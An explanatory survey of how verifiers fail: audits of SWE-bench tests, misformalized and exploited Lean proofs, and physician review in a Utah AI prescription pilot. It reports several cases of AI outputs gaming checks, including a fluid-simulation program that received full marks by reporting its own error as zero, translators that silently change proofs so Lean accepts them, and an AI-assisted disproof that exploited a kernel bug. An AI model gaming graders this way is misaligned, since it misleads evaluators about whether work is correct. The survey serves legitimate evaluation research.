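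Most of the audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects, and its successors. In each task, a model is given a project's code and an issue, a report of a problem the developers later fixed. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the developers' fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks for unfair tests and unclear issues, and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

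People who build collections of coding tasks usually check only that the developers' fix passes the tests and the original code fails them before admitting a task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows that a patch can pass, but not that every correct patch will pass or that every wrong one will fail.

### Review by maintainers

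In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the results of these tests with the judgements of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. Five AI models wrote the patches, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

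The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree about what counts as acceptable code, METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would approve about 23% of all patches, or 33% after adjustment. They would therefore reject about 60% of the patches that passed, or just over 40% after adjustment. METR summarizes the rejected share as "roughly half".

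Not all of these patches were wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons show that the answer was wrong. Poor quality was a common reason for some models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the improvement consisted of patches that the maintainers rejected only for quality. The 24-point gap therefore probably overstates how often the tests accepted a patch that did not work.

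METR describes several limits of the study. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the results do not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers could not run the tests and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covered one benchmark and one agent set-up, and newer models may do better.

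The baseline also comes from only 47 human patches, so the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins do not include this uncertainty. METR also told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made the maintainers more lenient.

Hiding who wrote the code was a sensible precaution. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had passed automated tests. For every type of change, reviewers who were less willing to accept an AI-written version outnumbered those who were more willing. The difference was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, where 146 reviewers rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher.

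### Stricter tests

Running more tests separates broken patches from merely untidy ones. The easiest source of extra tests is the project's own test suite, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on passing patches from three agents, and 7.8% of those patches failed.

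They then had a language model try to write tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily a fault. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged only 28.6% to be certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, look for gaps in the tests without needing any AI-written patches. One of their examples comes from Django, a web framework. The developers had changed how a function called `escape` formats text, and they also had to update `urlize`, which reads that text. One agent updated only `escape`, and its patch passed because no test ran `urlize`. The method finds and closes such gaps in four steps:

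1. Make a small change to the developers' fix that alters its behaviour, for example in `urlize`.
2. Run the original tests. If the altered fix still passes, the tests have a gap.
3. Ask a language model for a new test that the developers' fix passes and the altered one fails.
4. Discard the new test if it also fails when the developers' fix is rewritten without changing its behaviour.

At least one altered fix passed the original tests on 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In a sample of 77 of these tasks, the most common problem was that the tests tried too few inputs (56%), as in the leap-year example. Other tests skipped a path through the code that the fix had changed (19%), checked the result too loosely (17%) or did not account for the environment in which the program runs (8%).

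The new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, about 8.5% of those that had passed, and lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the rejected patches and found at most one debatable rejection. But an older method, described in *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), rejected 129 of the same agents' patches, and only 14 were among the 329. Each method missed most of what the other caught, so there are probably wrong patches that neither has found.

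Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs sometimes misread other text as the name of a test. Fixing this error exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate for this benchmark. Its new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete.

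New tests can be unfair too. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected theirs and found that on 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required some detail specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15.2%.

Even a test that looks valid can be disputed. One issue asked Django's developers to change how the program passes a database password. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches passed them but failed a new test that used a number as the password. Yu, Cao and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the system call involved accepts only text. Someone reading the issue more strictly might object that it never asked for numeric passwords to work.

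A quick way to look for weak tests is to remove one piece of the developers' fix and see whether the rest still passes. *Veritas* (2026) reports that it did on 36 of 106 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark.

### Tests that reject correct code

Audits of tasks that models fail have mostly found the opposite error. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

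- On 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of the developers' fix that the task didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
- On 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

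Passing such tests can even be a sign that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

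Many of these flaws, such as tests that are too strict and descriptions that leave out requirements, also cause false rejections. Tests that cover too little, which cause false acceptances, were the main flaw on 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

These percentages probably understate false acceptance. When Yu, Cao and colleagues added tests to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than they fell on SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer may not notice that a test is missing until a wrong patch passes. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was even less suited to finding weak tests, because it left out the tasks that o3 passed consistently.

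METR's estimate of false rejection was much lower. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). Most of the difference from OpenAI's 59.4% is probably because OpenAI audited tasks that models had repeatedly failed. Models keep failing a task when its tests reject correct patches, so such an audit will find many of these tests.

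The 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found make up 16% of the whole benchmark, but the tasks it did not audit may include more. METR's sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%. OpenAI counted tasks with flawed tests or descriptions, while METR counted issues on which a particular rejected patch was acceptable. These counts can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong for another reason.

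Zhang, Xu and colleagues provide direct evidence of the selection effect. They audited SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. Two AI models compared each test with the issue, and when either suspected a test was unfair, coding agents wrote alternative fixes to see whether the tests rejected them. The researchers also had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each task eight times. The table shows the share of tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes, and a similar comparison based on human labels.

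| Basis for the verdict | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Either AI model's confirmed verdict | 74% | 20% |
| Both AI models' confirmed verdicts | 68% | 13% |
| Human labels of mismatches between the issue and the developers' fix | 61% | 21% |

Adding the missing requirements to the task descriptions supported these verdicts. The model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight on the repaired tasks, with no change on the unrepaired ones. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

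A failed test is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong answer on tasks that a model never solves. False acceptances showed no such pattern, making up 26% of the distinct patches that passed and between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted a patch as wrong only if they could reproduce a fault by running it, and they could not tell whether another 37% were correct. New tests based on these faults caught only about a quarter of the false acceptances.

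Repairing a test can correct both the rejection of correct code and the acceptance of faulty code. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) graded the same patches before and after such repairs. In one case, the old tests rejected three patches that passed once the tests stopped requiring a detail of the developers' fix. In another, a patch that had passed the old tests failed the repaired ones because it had fixed many instances of a fault but missed five.

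### Inputs on which programs disagree

Writing a test normally requires knowing the right output, which can be as hard as solving the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* by training a model to read two programs for the same problem and find a valid input on which their outputs differ. For the leap-year task, given a correct function and the faulty one, the model might produce the input 1900.

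The system then runs all the candidate programs on each input. A program gets one vote for each input on which its output is the most common, and the system selects the program with the most votes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on five sets of competition problems. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 64 programs for each problem, and both voting methods used 512 inputs.

| Benchmark | One program, no voting | Voting on random inputs | Voting on inputs chosen to separate programs |
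|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2 | 70.4 | 73.7 |
| OJBench | 28.9 | 34.1 | 34.9 |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| CodeForces | 33.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 |

The chosen inputs helped more than random ones on every benchmark, though only slightly on OJBench. They also exposed an error that one benchmark's tests had missed. Two programs had passed all the tests for a problem, but on a new list of seven numbers one returned 159 and the other 167. At least one had to be wrong, and inspection showed that the program that returned 167 had ignored a rule of the problem.

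As with any majority vote, an error that most of the candidates share will still win.

Agreement among candidates can also reveal a faulty grader. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found 28 defects in their own benchmark's verifiers, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer. The reference answer had used a scale factor not given in the task.

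But such agreement is only a reason to investigate. In another case, four candidates agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring its area, while the grading process had not.

One of the two false acceptances shows why a verifier should calculate results itself. The task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow, and the verifier relied on an error measure that the program itself reported. A 134-line program with no simulation received full marks by using formulas printed in the task and reporting an error of zero.

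### Audits assisted by AI agents

AI agents can inspect far more tests than people can, but they miss some flaws and report others that don't exist. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the human engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases where the agents had flagged a category of flaw. The agents were least reliable at finding tests that covered too little. They gave this as the main flaw on about 30 tasks, while the engineers did so on about 69.

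*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the same benchmark and shows how much checking such audits need. In the last of three rounds of repair, two audits by AI models, one of them with a human auditor, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking every flag and found that 45 tasks had been flagged by mistake. The audits also missed many flaws. The team repaired 119 tasks by stating a missing requirement, and only 25 of these came from confirmed flags. A final review of the whole benchmark found the other 94.

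To check a repaired description, the team gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix. The repair counted only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution shows that the description contains enough information to pass the tests, but not that the tests would reject a wrong solution. The team discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing new ones. In one of those tasks, a patch could pass even if its storage function saved nothing.

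In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained, so their tests can have rejected few correct patches from this model. The score is much less informative about how often they accept incorrect patches, because weak tests would also raise it.

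## Audits of proofs that a proof checker accepted

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a test suite. A proof checker verifies each step, and its acceptance comes closer to certainty than any other verifier's. However, the checker accepts a proof of a statement in its own formal language, and that statement may differ from the intended problem.

### What Lean checks

Lean is the proof checker that mathematicians use most. A user writes a formal statement of the claim and a proof that derives it from axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Users can cite theorems from a shared library, mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

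Lean can accept a statement as well formed even if it is false. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version that looks right but covers all "natural numbers". In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, but Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof.

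A complete proof that the kernel accepts is stronger evidence for the formal statement than passed tests or the approval of a model or a human expert. The statement could be false only if the axioms, the checking software or the computer had a fault.

A recent example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its output varies, at least one input must have a substantial influence on the output. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had checked it and human experts had understood it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues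 (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain the argument in four main steps and relate each to earlier mathematics.

Lean's check rules out invalid steps, and experts who read the proof can tell whether the theorem is the one mathematicians wanted. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem, with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs in that release had yet been understood by any human.

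### From the problem to the reported result

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces how a problem in ordinary language becomes a reported result, a process in which the proof checker's kernel checks only one stage.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Does the kernel check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poses a problem | The problem is false, ambiguous or not what its author meant | No |
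| A person or model translates it into a formal statement | The statement has a different meaning | No |
| A person or model writes a proof | A step does not follow | Yes |
| Software runs the kernel and records the verdict | The software reports success for a proof that the kernel never checked | No |
| Someone reports the result | The report claims more than the formal statement does | No |

A problem can contain an error before anyone translates it into formal language. One problem in the benchmark ProverBench gives an equation's general solution with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation would be false.

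The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a command called `apply?` could report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's normal check. At least three of the proofs DeepSeek claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

The last stage caused confusion after OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers. According to Xena, Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who learned only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

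### Three versions of one theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses the extreme value theorem to show how translation can go wrong: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the number line, a compact set is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends. The table describes three formal versions of the theorem for a continuous function *f* on a compact set *K*.

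| Version | Formal claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If *K* is not empty, some point *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in *K* | Yes |
| Missing assumption | The same claim, but *K* may be empty | No, because an empty set has no point *x* |
| Swapped order | For every *y* in *K*, some point *x* in *K* satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Yes, trivially, because *x* can be *y* itself |

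All three versions compile. The version with the quantifiers swapped does not require *f* to have a maximum, because it lets *x* depend on *y*. It holds even for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, which has no maximum.

Requiring a proof eliminates the version with the missing assumption, because it has no valid proof. But the swapped version has a one-line proof, which a model will find more easily than a proof of the real theorem. If a user keeps only the translations that a model can prove, the remaining mistranslations will tend to be those that made the problem easier.

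The assumption that the set is not empty is also missing from the English sentence, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation is therefore false, and a faithful one has to add the assumption.

### How common misformalizations are

The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems, each written in both ordinary language and Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions did not match for more than half of the problems. Many of the Lean versions were easier, for example because they left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption or included the answer. Another 16 problems could not be proved as written. Ospanov and colleagues corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements.

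They also measured how much these mismatches inflated results by having one model translate the problems and another prove them, then comparing each proved theorem with the original competition problem. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems in the original benchmark, but only 49.2% of the test problems had an accepted proof that also answered the original problem without greatly simplifying it. The positive predictive value of Lean's acceptance was therefore about 63%, even though every accepted proof was valid. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, for a positive predictive value of about 94%.

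Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F and four other benchmarks with programs that check for common faults. Many of these faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean. The programs also check for contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. One problem in an earlier version of CombiBench had such assumptions, so it had a trivial proof.

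The programs raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. For 398 of the warnings, Lean could certify the fault, for example by checking a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These counts are not error rates, because several of the versions are copies of the same benchmark and some of the other warnings are false alarms. The counts also leave out most errors of meaning, which such programs can't detect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the faulty statements and found that this could raise or lower models' scores, since some faults make a problem trivial and others make it impossible.

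*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open problems. Its maintainers sort misformalizations by where they arise:

- **Translation:** the original is accurate and explicit, but the formal statement differs from it.
- **Underspecified:** the original is accurate but leaves out a detail, such as that a set is not empty.
- **Source:** the original is not what its author intended.

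The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations. At least 83% were translation errors, which a careful comparison with the original could have caught. The rest include cases in which the original itself was incomplete or wrong. The collection may still contain unnoticed errors.

### When the original wording is the problem

Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether, for a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, there are infinitely many *n* for which *f*(*n*) is not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions. For instance, if the (*k* − 2)th power of some prime divides every value of *f*, the answer is trivially no. The revised question excludes this case and some values of *k*.

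Erdős Problem 728 had the opposite fault, because a literal reading made the answer trivially yes. It concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *a*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *a*. The question was whether *a* + *b* can exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n* infinitely often, with *a* and *b* each at least a fixed fraction of *n*.

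That wording allows *b* to equal *n*. Both products are then *a*! × *n*!, so one always divides the other. The sum *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by *a*, which is larger than any fixed multiple of log *n* once *n* is large enough. Lean would accept this argument, which correctly answers the question as worded, but Erdős almost certainly did not mean to ask that question.

According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the problem's wording was vague and Erdős's intention unclear when Kevin Barreto announced a first Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro then supplied a further argument, and Harmonic's theorem-proving system, Aristotle, turned it into a new formal proof two days later. The final theorem requires *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by at least a fixed fraction, which rules out the trivial solution. Problem #728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognized as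 solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution known. Lean could not determine which reading of the problem deserved that recognition, so people had to decide, as they do when a coding task leaves out a requirement.

### How a translator can hide an error

People also use Lean to check written arguments. A language model translates each step into Lean, which then checks the result. A false step has no proof if it is translated faithfully, so a model whose task is to produce code that Lean accepts can succeed only by changing the step.

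Suppose a student writes "*x*² = 4, so *x* = 2", forgetting that *x* could be −2. Lean would reject a faithful translation of this step, and the student would learn of the mistake. But the model might add the assumption that *x* is positive, perhaps because most textbook versions of the exercise include it. Lean would then accept the step, and the student would believe it was correct.

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built LeanSide, a system that checks students' proofs in this way. It is meant to preserve a student's reasoning even when it is wrong, since silently repairing an error would defeat its purpose. Guo and colleagues say that such translators usually aim instead to produce Lean code that compiles. LeanSide also shows students its interpretation of each step in ordinary language, so they have a chance to spot any change to their reasoning.

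A translator has silently repaired an error in research too. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalized in Lean. The draft needed a function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. After Aristotle finished, the mathematicians noticed that ChatGPT's function did not have this property, which confused them because Lean had accepted the proof. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked, and they used the new function in their paper. The theorem was true, but Lean's acceptance was not evidence that ChatGPT's draft was correct.

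Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, raise the same objection to OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. This doesn't put the theorem in doubt, because Lean accepted the proof and OpenAI took the formal statement from the Formal Conjectures collection, changing only the notation and packaging. But readers who want to know whether the written argument is sound still have to check it themselves.

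Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. This worst-case result gives no estimate of how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

Repeated correction makes the problem worse. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang and colleagues compared versions of their translation agent with and without access to Lean's error messages. The messages greatly increased the number of translations that compiled, but nearly half of this gain came from translations that failed the check of meaning. As in training against a faulty grader, the agent improved more on what the verifier measured than on correctness.

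### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd, always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof that he had produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the account of Lean's chief architect. The kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, so an invalid expression could get through. Kumar's code used this to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The episode therefore has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

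A user is unlikely to trigger this bug by accident. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the invalid expression, so Kumar's code had to send the definition directly to the kernel. The exploit also worked in comparator, a Lean tool that checks submitted proofs under stricter conditions, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but a week-old version of it still accepted the disproof because of a different bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code.

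Using two checkers with independent bugs protects well against accidents, since a proof that happens to trigger one bug will rarely trigger the other. It protects less well against a search for something that passes both checkers. Kumar's disproof used the spot that the kernel never inspected to hold exactly the kind of expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

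In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialized in cybersecurity had helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from published proofs, so they only partly address Paulson's doubt, but they show that a second checker can detect real faults in the first.

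Human reviewers also caught the false disproof. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was cheating. One party to a bet in that post still predicts that within a year a false proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny. The September release notes from Lean (2026) list three further soundness faults that AI adversarial testing found and the developers fixed.

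### Reading the formal statement

The most direct protection against misformalization is to have someone who knows both Lean and the subject read the formal statement. That person can ignore the proof, even if it runs to millions of lines. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and anyone competent in Lean would notice the fault in it.

Other statements are much harder to read because they depend on long chains of definitions. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the statement means, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left out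 one of the groups, the claim that the list is complete would have been false. But this reasoning works only for mistakes that make a statement false. A definition that was too broad might have made the theorem easier to prove.

In the human audits by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of expert reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of translations. One disputed translation left out a property that Lean's type system already guaranteed, and the reviewers disagreed about whether this guarantee counted as stating the property.

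Writing the formal statement before anyone has a proof helps, because the translator can't adjust it to fit the proof. Formal Conjectures already contained a formal statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, when a counterexample was found. Mathematicians confirmed the counterexample with a Lean proof that the statement was false.

### Proving sanity checks

A reader can also test a statement by using Lean to prove simple facts about it. Substituting 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* reveals the error in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. For the extreme value theorem, a reader could delete the assumptions that *f* is continuous and *K* is compact. The swapped version can still be proved without them, which is a clear sign that it isn't the intended theorem.

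More than a third of the statements in Formal Conjectures are there to check its definitions, either as tests or as basic facts about them. Its maintainers also run automated provers on the open problems, looking for both proofs and disproofs. Most of the successes they inspect come from misformalized statements, so an unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is a reason to reread the formal statement.

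A faulty statement doesn't always invalidate the result. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so it also proved the intended theorem. Sanity checks can only expose faults that someone thought to test for, so a statement that passes them may still be unfaithful.

### Asking models to compare meanings

Language models can compare many more statements than people can. Mohammad and Sheikh tested several automatic checks on pairs of theorems and translations. They had altered most of the pairs by fixed rules, such as dropping an assumption. The table shows how many unfaithful translations each check caught when it wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the faithful ones.

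| Check | Unfaithful translations caught |
|---|---|
| Does it compile? | 11% |
| Can Lean prove it within a time limit? | 41% |
| Does it match the original when translated back? | 59% |
| Does a language model judge it faithful? | 63% |
| Do the right consequences follow from it? | 90% |

In the last check, which is their own, a language model lists claims that should follow from the original theorem and others that should not, and Lean tests which of them follow from the translation. If 19.4% of translations were unfaithful, as Mohammad and Sheikh found for one translator, the share of faithful translations would rise from 81% to 92% among those the model judge accepted, and to 97% among those this check accepted.

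The 90% figure may be too high, because the check looks for the same four kinds of error that the researchers inserted. On 384 translations by a real model, the check agreed with experts somewhat less than they agreed with each other (kappa 0.77 against 0.81), but much more than the model judge did (0.58).

The check also has a logical problem, because any two provable statements imply each other. Lean can prove either one without using the other. With unlimited time, the check would therefore find that the faithful version of the extreme value theorem follows from the swapped one. It can distinguish them only because Lean is limited to 30 seconds per claim. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in a related test by requiring each derivation to use the statement it starts from.

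Model judges become much less reliable when a translator can keep trying until the judge accepts. Ospanov and colleagues tested a judge on translations by a model called Herald. With one attempt per problem, the judge accepted translations for 49.6% of the test problems and human reviewers accepted 55.3%. With up to 128 attempts, the judge accepted 97.5% and the humans only 62.7%. The judge was slightly too strict on single attempts, but with repeated attempts, more than a third of the translations it accepted were wrong.

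Zhang and colleagues got better results by requiring two judges to give a high grade. In a random sample of 59 cases from another system, human majorities confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that both judges had accepted. Only 10 of the 13 rejections were right, so the method was more likely to be wrong when it rejected a translation than when it accepted one.

GPT-5.2's rejections became much less informative with newer translators. When it graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled, but a review by AI models classified only four of these as translation errors. One of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, which had written some of the translations. Even so, a high share of false alarms among rejections is expected when translators make so few errors.

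### Adding a second kernel

Unlike the other remedies, a second kernel can catch a bug in the first, provided that its developers wrote it independently and the user keeps it up to date. Running one on a very large proof can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the proof once.

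Checking a proof with more kernels does not catch misformalization, because every kernel checks the same formal statement. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that stops at zero. The primes 3 and 3 then appear to work for the target 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Of the 999,998 even targets tested, 3 + 3 gave the right sum only for 6.

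## Field evidence from medicine and protein design

A proof checker gives a definite answer to a precisely stated question. Medicine rarely has such a verifier, so developers and regulators often ask instead whether clinicians agree with an AI system. Protein designers also rely on an imperfect verifier, a program that predicts a protein's structure, but they then make and test the proteins to see how often designs that pass this check actually work.

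### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then proposes a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions, and excludes controlled substances.

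The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. Physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Every phase includes how often physicians agree with the AI as a benchmark.

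In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. The study, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025), used a language model as well as human experts to compare the answers. Company scientists wrote it, and no independent reviewers had checked it by July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

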